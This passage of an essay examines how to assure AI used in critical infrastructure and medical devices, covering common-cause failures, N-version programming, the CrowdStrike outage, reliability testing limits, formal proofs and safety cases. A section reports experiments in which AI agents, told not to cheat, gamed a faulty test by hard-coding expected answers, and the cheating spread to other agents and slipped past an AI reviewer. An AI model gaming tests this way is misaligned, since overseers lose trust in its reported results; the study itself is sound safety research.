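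This reply works well for failures that happen to one patient at a time, because monitoring can detect a pattern before many people are hurt. It works less well for a common-cause failure, which could affect every user before anyone counts the first cases. Gradual updates help, because a fault in a new version then reaches only some devices at first. Fixed limits on what the controller may do also help, and supporters of this view should welcome them if they improve the results.

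### When the population changes

A result also holds only for people and conditions like those in the study. The learned insulin controllers that Kwon and colleagues tested in simulation did noticeably worse on patients they hadn't trained on. Real groups of patients can differ too. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* reports that 60% of very young children using automated delivery had any adverse event, compared with 32% of those receiving standard care. Many studies of AI devices would miss differences like this. Hayes reports that only 29% of the clinical studies reported on subgroups by sex, and 23% by age.

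The usual and sensible answer is to keep measuring after release and to restrict the system to groups in which it has done well. This requires someone to collect the data and have the authority to stop the system, and outcomes have to appear soon enough to be useful. Glucose readings arrive every few minutes, while the effect of a poor pacemaker setting on a patient's heart might take years to show.

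### Grids and markets

Researchers can randomly assign 168 people to two kinds of insulin pump, but a country has only one power grid. Large blackouts may be decades apart, so even a long comparison of blackout rates before and after introducing AI would show almost nothing about AI's effect. Changes in demand, weather and the mix of power stations would also affect those rates.

Performance on some grid tasks is easy to measure. Operators can run an old and a new wind forecast side by side every day and see which is closer, because the forecasts don't affect the wind. They can also assign routine scheduling to two programs on randomly chosen days and compare the costs. Emergency control is much harder to test. Engineers can replay the data from a past blackout, but the recording can't show how the grid would have responded to different commands. For that they need a simulator, which may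 itself be inaccurate.

A trading firm can split its orders at random between two programs and soon learn which one gets better prices. But it would learn nothing from this test about crashes that happen only when many firms use similar programs.

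## The case for designing infrastructure to survive AI failure

Some people focus on failures that no test of a single program would reveal, such as a market crash that happens only when many trading firms use similar software. They expect every component to fail eventually, however carefully engineers check it or measure its results, so they put most of their effort into the system around it. They want a hospital to be able to treat patients when its software stops, and a grid failure to cut power to one city instead of a whole region.

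*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) applies this view to AI in physical equipment. It argues that such AI can handle the kinds of uncertainty anticipated in training but struggles with cascades, in which one failure overloads other parts or gives them false information. It therefore recommends giving the AI only bounded autonomy.

### Perrow and Leveson on why accidents happen

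The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984), the best-known argument for expecting accidents, after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He described systems by two properties. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't readily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last with little slack, so nobody has time to work out what is happening. At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the valve was closed and cut back the emergency cooling water that the reactor needed.

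Perrow argued that a system with complex interactions and tight coupling will eventually have an accident in which small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. He also doubted that better management could prevent them. Complex interactions require people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires fast, rehearsed responses under central control, and it is hard for one organisation to do both.

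AI probably makes a system worse in both respects. A learned component responds to patterns that no engineer chose, which adds interactions nobody designed. It also acts faster than the people it replaces, so operators have less time to notice a mistake.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, argues that an accident happens when a system's controls fail to keep it within its safety limits, and that this can happen even when no part has broken. Every controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a model of the process it controls. If the model is wrong, sound reasoning can lead to a harmful command or to no command at all. In 2003, FirstEnergy's dispatchers did nothing because the grid looked healthy on their screens.

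Analysts using Leveson's method for finding such hazards go through a system's commands one by one. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if a controller gives it, omits it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. They also examine managers and regulators, who help control the grid through decisions about matters such as tree trimming.

Perrow and Leveson disagree about what can be done. Perrow thought society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power, because nobody could make them safe enough. In a later book, *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), he proposed breaking up large concentrations of people, hazardous materials and economic power so that any one disaster would do less damage. Leveson is more optimistic about engineering. She and her colleagues argue that Perrow gave up on it too early because he mainly considered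 one remedy, redundancy.

The history of blackouts partly supports both Leveson and Perrow. Investigators of the 2003 and 2025 blackouts identified specific controls that could have stopped the cascades, as Leveson would expect. But they identified those controls only afterwards, which is Perrow's point. An operator can act on both arguments by removing the hazards analysis finds and adding slack in case it misses some.

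### Why duplicates fail together

The usual protection against a failing part is a second one. Suppose a control room has two computers, and each is out of action one time in 1,000. If they fail independently, both are out one time in a million. But if 5% of each computer's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood or a shared power supply, both are out about one time in 20,000:

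0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000

This is fifty times worse than if the failures were independent. A third computer of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

These are common-cause failures, and with software the shared portion of failures can be close to 100%. A copy of a program contains the same design faults as the original, so it fails on the same input, as FirstEnergy's backup server did.

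In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each student wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. A program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

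Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million further tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced only about 127. Eight programs failed at once on two tests. One Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected by chance, so the common mistakes didn't come just from shared teaching.

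The students had made similar reasoning errors. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one student forgot a case when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that capable people go wrong in the same places.

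The published counts also allow a rough calculation of how much voting would have helped, assuming that three programs are chosen at random and the vote fails if at least two of them fail.

| System | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| Average single program | 702 |
| Vote among three programs, as they actually failed | 37 |
| Vote among three programs, if failures were independent | 1 |

Voting would have cut failures by a factor of about 19, a worthwhile improvement. But an engineer who assumed that failures were independent would have expected a factor of several hundred and approved a system that failed more than 30 times as often as calculated.

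Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper was already cautious. Its experiment covered one application, the programs had at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works. They advised waiting for more evidence before using the method where lives depend on it.

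*Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) points out that language models have revived the question by making extra versions cheap. But versions written by one model are probably less independent than the students' programs, because they all come from the same training.

### Agents built on one model

A company might use several AI agents to check each other's work. In a control room, one agent could draft a plan for switching power lines, a second could check it and a third could approve it. If all three run on the same language model, they may make the same mistakes, as copies of any other program would. Unlike Knight and Leveson's students, they may also influence each other, since the second and third agents read what the first one wrote.

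In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured the effect of this influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received instructions not to cheat and a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. It could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat, for instance by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer.

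In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid added an AI reviewer that read each submission, and it approved only one cheat out of 172. But agents still picked up the method from the record. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat there, nearly always labelled "rejected", 59 cheated themselves.

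The cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

These results apply only partly to infrastructure. Every task was a programming problem that nobody could solve honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. No agent controlled equipment. Most experiments used only one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Other OpenAI models and two open models also copied cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Even in the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

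The experiments are much better evidence that three agents sharing a record should not be counted as three independent checks, and that testing each agent alone won't show how they behave together. A utility could reduce the problem by hiding the first agent's conclusion from the checker, or by using a different model or an ordinary power-flow calculation for the check. Vaid also found that warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after, so an agent that spots a fault in a switching plan should be able to raise it before anyone approves the plan.

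### The CrowdStrike update

Shared faults are just as common in ordinary commercial software. CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security program that runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so that attackers can't easily turn it off. On 19 July 2024 the company sent its customers a small file with new rules for detecting attacks. One rule referred to a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed. Falcon loads when a computer starts, so many machines crashed again at every restart.

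CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. Hospitals postponed operations, banks lost some services, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at about a third of the US hospitals whose networks they could observe.

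Microsoft estimated that the affected machines made up less than 1% of all Windows computers. The harm was so large because big organisations that run essential services tend to buy the same security software. A spare computer didn't help if it also ran Falcon.

Events like this are not rare. At least eight American systems failed between 12 and 17 November 2026, according to The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (2026). Microsoft 365 went down, partly because of a bug present since July. The Federal Aviation Administration halted takeoffs nationwide after a flood of network traffic disrupted its ageing equipment.

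Such failures make it hard to divide software into consumer products and critical ones. Nobody had assessed Falcon as a safety function, and CrowdStrike warned customers in its terms of use that it wasn't fault-tolerant or meant for places that need fail-safe performance. Falcon became critical when hospitals installed it on the computers that held their patients' records. A product can become critical without any change to its code, and without its maker knowing.

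People who design for resilience generally prefer to leave widely used software as it is and make sure that the essential service can continue without it. Holding all such software to the standards of a pacemaker would be extremely expensive, and most of the cost would fall on people who use it for spreadsheets. Makers of widely used software can also release updates in stages, as CrowdStrike has done with its rule files since the outage. The same reasoning applies to a general-purpose language model, which is a consumer product when it drafts a birthday invitation but not when it summarises alarms for a dispatcher.

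### Updates that bypass the change process

Many CrowdStrike customers had set Falcon to stay one or two versions behind the latest release, so that other people would discover any faults first. But this setting covered only the program, not the rule files, which reached every customer at once.

AI features create a similar gap. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, an article by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes three ways AI can change without anyone filing a change request. Software that passed the utility's review long ago may gain an AI feature because its vendor switches one on. An employee may connect an approved tool to a new source of data. Or the vendor may update the model, so dispatchers see different recommendations on the same screen.

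North American utilities already follow a standard for controlling changes, CIP-010. For the systems it covers, a utility must keep a baseline record, including the operating system, installed software and security patches, and must authorise and document any change to it. But if an AI model runs on the vendor's servers, an update can alter the model's behaviour without changing the baseline.

Suppose a model ranks alarms by urgency, and an update makes it slightly worse at recognising a failing transformer without changing any file on the utility's computers. The dispatchers may not notice until a transformer fails, and the engineers who investigate will find no change in the log to explain it.

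A utility could detect some of these changes by keeping a few hundred old alarms with known causes and running them through the model every night. If the ranking shifted, staff would investigate before relying on the model again. The utility could also insist on a contract that fixes the model's version until it has tested the next one. Both measures require the utility to know which products contain AI, so Ampyx Cyber recommends starting with an inventory. The consultancy sells this kind of advice, and the incidents it cites happened outside the utility sector, so it is still unclear how often unannounced updates affect grids.

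### Load-Bearing and the New York inquiry

New York has begun to compile such an inventory. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, as Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*. They must also disclose their AI policies, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities will have to report twice a year.

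The commission's concerns include hallucinations, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". Utilities in the state already use AI to predict outages and to find overgrown vegetation in drone images. Finding overgrowth could prevent a repeat of the tree contacts of 2003, but only if someone notices when the model stops detecting it. The order starts an inquiry, so it is not evidence that any utility has used AI badly. A list of uses doesn't show which services would stop if a model failed, so the commission would have to ask utilities how they would work without each one.

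*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the broader argument for acting early, warning that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet, and notes that they have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

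They expect the problem to get harder for two reasons. First, grid operators are coming to rely on AI, while AI relies on data centres that need electricity, water and telecommunications. An AI tool that helps restart a grid after a blackout is of little use if the blackout has cut its connection to the data centre. Second, as AI gradually replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in or return to the old way of working.

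Pendleton and colleagues base their recommendations to federal and state governments and companies on established ways of introducing risky technology into critical systems. Their main recommendation is to add resilience measures now, while companies are still building and have the money and motive to include them. This timing seems right, because it is easier to keep a manual procedure than to recreate one after the people who knew it have retired.

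The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, also wants operational resilience to be a central aim of AI security policy. It held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026. Some of its members sell security products and stand to gain from some of the resulting spending.

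### Complexity, cost and measurement

Knight and Leveson noted that redundancy can lower a system's overall reliability because extra components add more things that can fail. Suppose a protective relay misses one dangerous fault in 100 and wrongly disconnects a healthy line once in 10 years. If engineers add a second, independent relay and either relay can disconnect the line, the pair misses only one fault in 10,000. But the pair wrongly disconnects the line once in five years, which can start a cascade of failures on a strained grid. Perrow also worried about redundancy because each safeguard adds interactions of its own.

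Supporters can reply that resilience often means loosening connections rather than adding parts. Most of New England kept its power in 2003 by splitting off from the failing grid. Printed medication charts give a hospital a backup that shares almost nothing with its computers. These measures make a system simpler, at least during an emergency.

Designing infrastructure to survive AI failure costs money. Spare capacity sits idle on most days, as it does under the grid's N-1 rule, and staff have to practise emergency procedures they may never need. A company that pays for this may lose business to one that doesn't, while much of the benefit goes to the public. Regulators therefore have to require a minimum or let utilities recover the cost from customers, and both are unpopular when bills are already rising.

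Critics also point out that resilience is hard to measure. An engineer can compare a safety function's failure rate with the permitted rate, but a region that has gone twenty years without a blackout may be resilient or just lucky. As a partial answer, PCAST, the council that advised the US president on science and technology, recommended performance goals that define the minimum service each kind of infrastructure must be able to deliver. For example, a regulator might require a water company to be able to supply every household with drinking water for three days without its control-room software.

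The company can test such a goal by turning the software off on a quiet Sunday, running the pumps by hand and recording how many households lose water. If it refuses because the drill would be too dangerous, that suggests to the regulator that the system can't run safely without the software. But a drill covers only failures that someone has thought of, usually in good weather with extra staff on duty. A good result justifies some confidence, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the software and the telephones failed together during a storm.

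### Patients who can't wait for recovery

The hardest objection to answer is that people can be harmed before the system recovers. Restoring a pacemaker an hour after it fails does nothing for a dependent patient who has already died. A society can survive the loss of a few hundred devices, but the patients who depend on them have no backup.

Using several independent designs can make a failure that affects everyone much less likely, even if the average harm stays the same. Suppose a million patients have pacemakers of one design, with a 1% chance each year of a serious fault that affects them all. On average, 10,000 patients are affected per year. If the same patients were divided equally among four independent designs with the same risk, the average would stay the same. At least one design would fail in about 4% of years instead of 1%, but each fault would affect 250,000 people instead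 of a million, and all four designs would fail in the same year only about once in 100 million years.

Hospitals would benefit a great deal, since surgeons can replace 250,000 devices much sooner than a million. Some patients who would otherwise have waited too long would get help in time. But each patient's chance of having a faulty device would still be 1%.

Supporters can answer that resilience also includes precautions taken before any harm occurs, such as releasing updates gradually and using backup circuits that suit the patient. These are good measures, but the first patients to receive an update still bear its risk, and their only real protection is a device that doesn't fail.

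## Can a very low failure rate be shown before deployment?

A pacemaker has to work from the first day, so someone has to establish its failure rate before a surgeon implants it. Two 1993 papers on ordinary software argued that testing can't show that a system meets the strictest reliability requirements. People who want to keep learned components out of safety functions think AI makes the problem worse. People who judge AI by outcomes reply that hospitals and utilities rarely have evidence of such low failure rates for their current practices.

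### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a device has a constant rate of λ dangerous failures per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without one is e<sup>-λ*T*</sup>, which falls to 5% when λ*T* is about 3. If a test of *T* hours ends with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*T*.

| Rate to show, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit | Time for a million units |
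|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>-5</sup> | 300,000 | 34 years | 18 minutes |
| 10<sup>-7</sup> | 30 million | 3,400 years | 30 hours |
| 10<sup>-9</sup> | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 125 days |

A single failure during the test raises the limit to about 4.7/*T*, so the testers would need nearly 60% more hours to show the same rate.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a stricter requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. A unit that just met it would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 units on test, the first failure would still take about 114 years to appear, on average.

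Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test. If the observer had no prior opinion, a system that has run for *T* hours without failing has a 50:50 chance of running for another *T* without failing. Strong prior beliefs can raise that figure, but then the observer's confidence comes mostly from those beliefs. In one of their examples, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but tests for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

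Later researchers have tried to make these prior beliefs more cautious. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider a collection of possible starting beliefs and use the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction. This keeps an assessor from choosing a convenient assumption, but it can't replace the missing hours of testing.

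### What a million devices can show

A million identical pacemakers would accumulate 3 billion hours in 125 days, but a million patients would already have them. A group that large would at least expose an unreliable design quickly. If the true failure rate were 10<sup>-6</sup> per hour, about one of the million would fail every hour.

The calculation also assumes that doctors report every dangerous failure. If they report only one in ten, the upper limit on the failure rate that can be inferred from a record with no reports is ten times higher. The calculation further assumes that the failure rate stays constant as the devices age. The battery fault in Boston Scientific's ACCOLADE pacemakers was concentrated in the last four years of battery life, so a million new devices could have run for 125 days with few signs of the fault.

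A single grid control centre never runs for enough hours to show a very low failure rate. Thirty years without a dangerous failure would give an upper limit of about 1.1 × 10<sup>-5</sup> failures per hour, slightly too high even for SIL 1, the least demanding grade. The operator would probably have replaced the software several times by then.

### Why debugging and extra versions don't close the gap

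Fixing each fault as it is found and extrapolating from the improvement can still take too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement for a 10-hour flight after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would require running the program for about 340,000 years.

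Testing and fixing software brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the average time between failures rose by a factor of 3.6 while the total running time rose by a factor of almost 12. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. Any fix can also introduce a new, possibly worse fault.

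Running several versions of a program doesn't avoid the problem either, because engineers can't measure how often the versions fail together. Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. Suppose two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, so the engineers might conclude that the versions fail independently. They would then underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

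Butler and Finelli call this a "terrible bind". Society can either accept less reliable systems or give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment. Ladkin (2005) thought engineers should stop claiming very low failure rates that they can't demonstrate.

In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop questions whether safety-critical software needs such a low failure rate. Other protections may stop a software failure from becoming an accident, and engineers correct the software once a failure has revealed a fault. Each fault can then cause only a limited number of accidents over the life of a fleet. This argument works well for aircraft, whose makers investigate incidents one at a time. It is less reassuring when a single fault could stop thousands of pacemakers on the same day.

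Some uses can also tolerate a failure rate far above 10<sup>-9</sup>. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately reliable robot might reduce the risk. A trial can demonstrate moderate reliability, so the case for the outcomes view is stronger for surgical robots than for pacemakers.

### Counting cases instead of hours

If a system handles *n* independent cases, such as patients or emergencies, without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its probability of failure per case is about 3/*n*. A perfect record with the first 100 patients in Utah's acne pilot would therefore still be compatible with a failure rate of 3%. Showing that a serious error affects fewer than one patient in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without a serious error.

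*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) provides a recent example of this calculation. Language models translated written requirements into a formal engineering notation, and a checker returned errors for them to correct. All 604 cases eventually passed, which gives an upper limit of about 0.5% on the failure rate. That limit applies only to prompts and models like those tested, and the checker could confirm only that the output followed the notation's rules.

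Under this rule, functions that act rarely need less testing. If a protective relay is allowed to fail once in 1,000 activations, it needs about 3,000 successful tests, which engineers can run on a simulator within days. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check their one-in-a-billion requirement if each input took a tenth of a second to test. It would take over a million years for a program that receives ten inputs a second, but 1.3 years for one that receives an input a day. The simulated emergencies must still resemble real ones, including those that nobody has seen yet.

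### Why learned components are harder to measure

A system's failure rate depends on its environment. Suppose a model that controls a substation fails only during heat waves, once every 1,000 heat-wave hours. If heat waves take up 1% of the year, its overall failure rate is 10<sup>-5</sup> per hour. If they take up 3%, the rate triples even though the model hasn't changed. Ordinary software can have the same problem, but engineers can read its rules to see which conditions matter.

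Correcting a learned component also invalidates much of the evidence that it is reliable. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that developers can't remove a single "bug" from a neural network by adjusting its parameters, because they don't know where the network went wrong. They usually have to retrain it, which may also change its other answers, so strictly the count of failure-free hours restarts at zero. If the maker of a million devices retrained the model every three months, no version would run for the 125 days needed to show a failure rate of 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour.

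Overall test results can also hide errors that cluster in rare situations. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) address this by keeping a separate estimate for each combination of conditions. They trained an object detector on driving images and counted how many of the people in the test images it found.

| Conditions | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
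| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall figure of 65% is far too high for fog at dawn or dusk, even though it is based on almost 25,000 people. The 25% estimate for those conditions is uncertain because it is based on only 22 people in the images. When Herd and colleagues changed their starting assumption, this estimate varied between 22% and 28%, while the estimate for clear days hardly changed.

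Engineers can use separate estimates for each situation to decide where to collect more data or restrict the system. But each situation needs its own evidence, and the number of situations grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with two values each, such as hot or mild weather and high or low demand, give 1,024 combinations. Engineers also have to sort the data correctly, because errors can distort the estimates. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as foggy, the detector's estimated performance in fog improved.

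They suggest collecting data in "shadow mode", in which the component runs on real inputs but doesn't affect the system. This is probably the best way to get realistic evidence before deployment. A grid operator could compare a model's recommendations with its dispatchers' decisions for a year without any risk to customers. But the year would provide only 8,760 hours of data, and the operator wouldn't see how the grid would have responded to the model's commands.

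A good test score can overstate a language model's reliability. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that reliability normally means the probability of running without failure over a number of future uses. If its errors are independent, a model that answers 99% of questions correctly has only a 37% chance of answering the next 100 without an error.

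### What a proof can cover

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of counting failures. Engineers write a precise statement about a program, such as "the radiation machine never fires at X-ray strength unless the turntable is in the X-ray position", and prove that it holds for every possible input and order of events.

Testing can't match that coverage, because a program with just two 32-bit inputs has about 18 billion billion combinations, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need 585 years to try them all. Trying to prove the statement about the turntable would probably also have exposed the Therac-25's race condition, because the proof would have had to cover an operator who edits the settings quickly.

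Engineers have proved strong properties of substantial programs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes CompCert, a compiler with a proof that it correctly translates C code into machine instructions. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers a whole program running under Linux on x86 processors, which are found in most PCs and servers. The proof applies to the finished machine code, so engineers don't have to trust the compiler that produced it.

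For ordinary software, the main obstacle has been cost. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

More effort won't remove every limit. A proof about the turntable, for example, would still assume that its position sensor works. Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, though in 1993 they knew of no such problem.

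### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations, so a computer can also prove statements about it. Suppose one unit in the network calculates 2*x* − *y* and outputs zero if the result is negative. If *x* lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and *y* between 0.4 and 0.6, the output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. A verification tool carries such ranges through the network, layer by layer, to find which final outputs are possible.

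The ranges tend to widen at each layer because this simple method ignores how the units' outputs are related. When the ranges become too wide to prove anything, the tool splits the problem into cases according to which units output zero. A network with 300 such units could have 2<sup>300</sup> cases, although good tools eliminate most of them in large groups.

In 2017, researchers at Stanford University verified networks of that size designed to help drones avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that almost all the networks would never output "clear of conflict" within a defined range of situations where another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Newer tools can handle networks with millions of parameters, but they mostly prove that small changes to one particular input won't change the answer.

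A system with that property gives stable answers, but they can still be wrong. A detector could miss the same pedestrian in every slightly altered version of an image and still pass. Nobody has a formula for all the images that contain a pedestrian in fog, so we can't state the property that matters most.

Controllers with a few numerical inputs are better candidates for formal proof. Engineers could try to prove that a small network never increases insulin when the glucose reading is below 70 mg/dL and falling. A language model that advises dispatchers is a very poor candidate, because there is no formal definition of good advice to check it against.

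### Security proofs for 123 libraries

AI has recently made proving properties of ordinary code much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

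The libraries already had fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library random inputs and check for crashes. The team turned the expected result of each test into a formal statement that the compiled program would finish normally for any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote proofs for 239 of these test programs, and a small, trusted part of the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs.

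Smith (2026) reports that Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

No person could review that much proof, but a simple program can reliably detect mistakes in it. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense in a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step and the model has to try again. This makes proof-writing an unusually good task for AI.

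People still have to decide what to prove, and they often get it wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit a benchmark for verified programming and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes writing specifications and choosing the right model of the system. They work for a verification company, but the audit supports their conclusion.

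A proof also depends on software it doesn't cover. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes random testing of a verified compression program. The tests found a memory error outside the proof, in the runtime of Lean, the language used to write both the program and its proof. The proofs for the 123 libraries similarly assume a simplified model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, and they apply to programs that do one thing at a time.

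For critical systems, the choice of which property to prove matters more than any of these gaps. Knight Capital's trading software kept running and sending orders on the morning the company lost $460 million, so even a correct proof that it could never crash would not have prevented the loss. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that bugs of this kind, which break the implicit rules for how software should work, rarely cause failures that automated tools detect.

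The project did include one proof of a more demanding kind, that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression algorithm follows its published standard. Such a proof needs an exact standard, and there isn't one for operating a power grid safely during a storm. The project also dealt with ordinary code. Using the same method on the program that runs a neural network would show that the program returns an answer, but not that the answer is safe.

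### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Since no single method is enough, engineers often combine several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence is a fact such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

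Suppose a company wants to show that an insulin pump gives a dangerous overdose less than once in 10 million hours (10<sup>-7</sup> per hour). The pump's learned controller proposes doses, and a simple limiter blocks any that are too large given the patient's glucose level and recent doses.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The controller proposes a dangerous dose less than once in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours in shadow mode with no dangerous proposals |
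| The limiter misses fewer than one dangerous dose in 10,000 | 30,000 simulated dangerous doses, all blocked, and a proof that its code follows its rule |
| The controller and the limiter don't fail for the same reason | Separate sensors and processors, and an analysis of shared faults |
| The pump stays this safe in use | After release, 10,000 users for 125 days with no overdose |

If the first three claims are true, the overdose rate is below 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour. Showing this by testing the whole pump would take 30 million hours. Splitting the problem reduces this to 3,000 hours and 30,000 simulated cases, and this reduction is much of the appeal of runtime assurance. The combined result is slightly less certain, because each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong.

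The company's calculation depends on the third claim. If both parts used the same glucose sensor, and a false reading caused both to fail once in 100,000 hours, the true failure rate would be at least 10<sup>-5</sup> per hour. This is 100 times higher than the company calculated, even though all its tests had passed.

Engineers can rely less on independence if the limiter is simple enough to have no faults. They then estimate the probability that it contains any fault, instead of how often it fails. A fault is either there or not, and it doesn't become more likely when the controller makes a mistake, so engineers can multiply the controller's failure rate by this probability. But the probability comes largely from judgement, and the limiter must also have the right rule and correct sensor readings.

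Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that safety cases also assume a fixed system. If a vendor updates the model, the safety case no longer describes the system in use.

### Looking for reasons to say yes

Leveson has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away contrary evidence. The unjustified probability of 4 × 10<sup>-9</sup> in the Therac-25's safety analysis may be an example.

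The best-known bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway.

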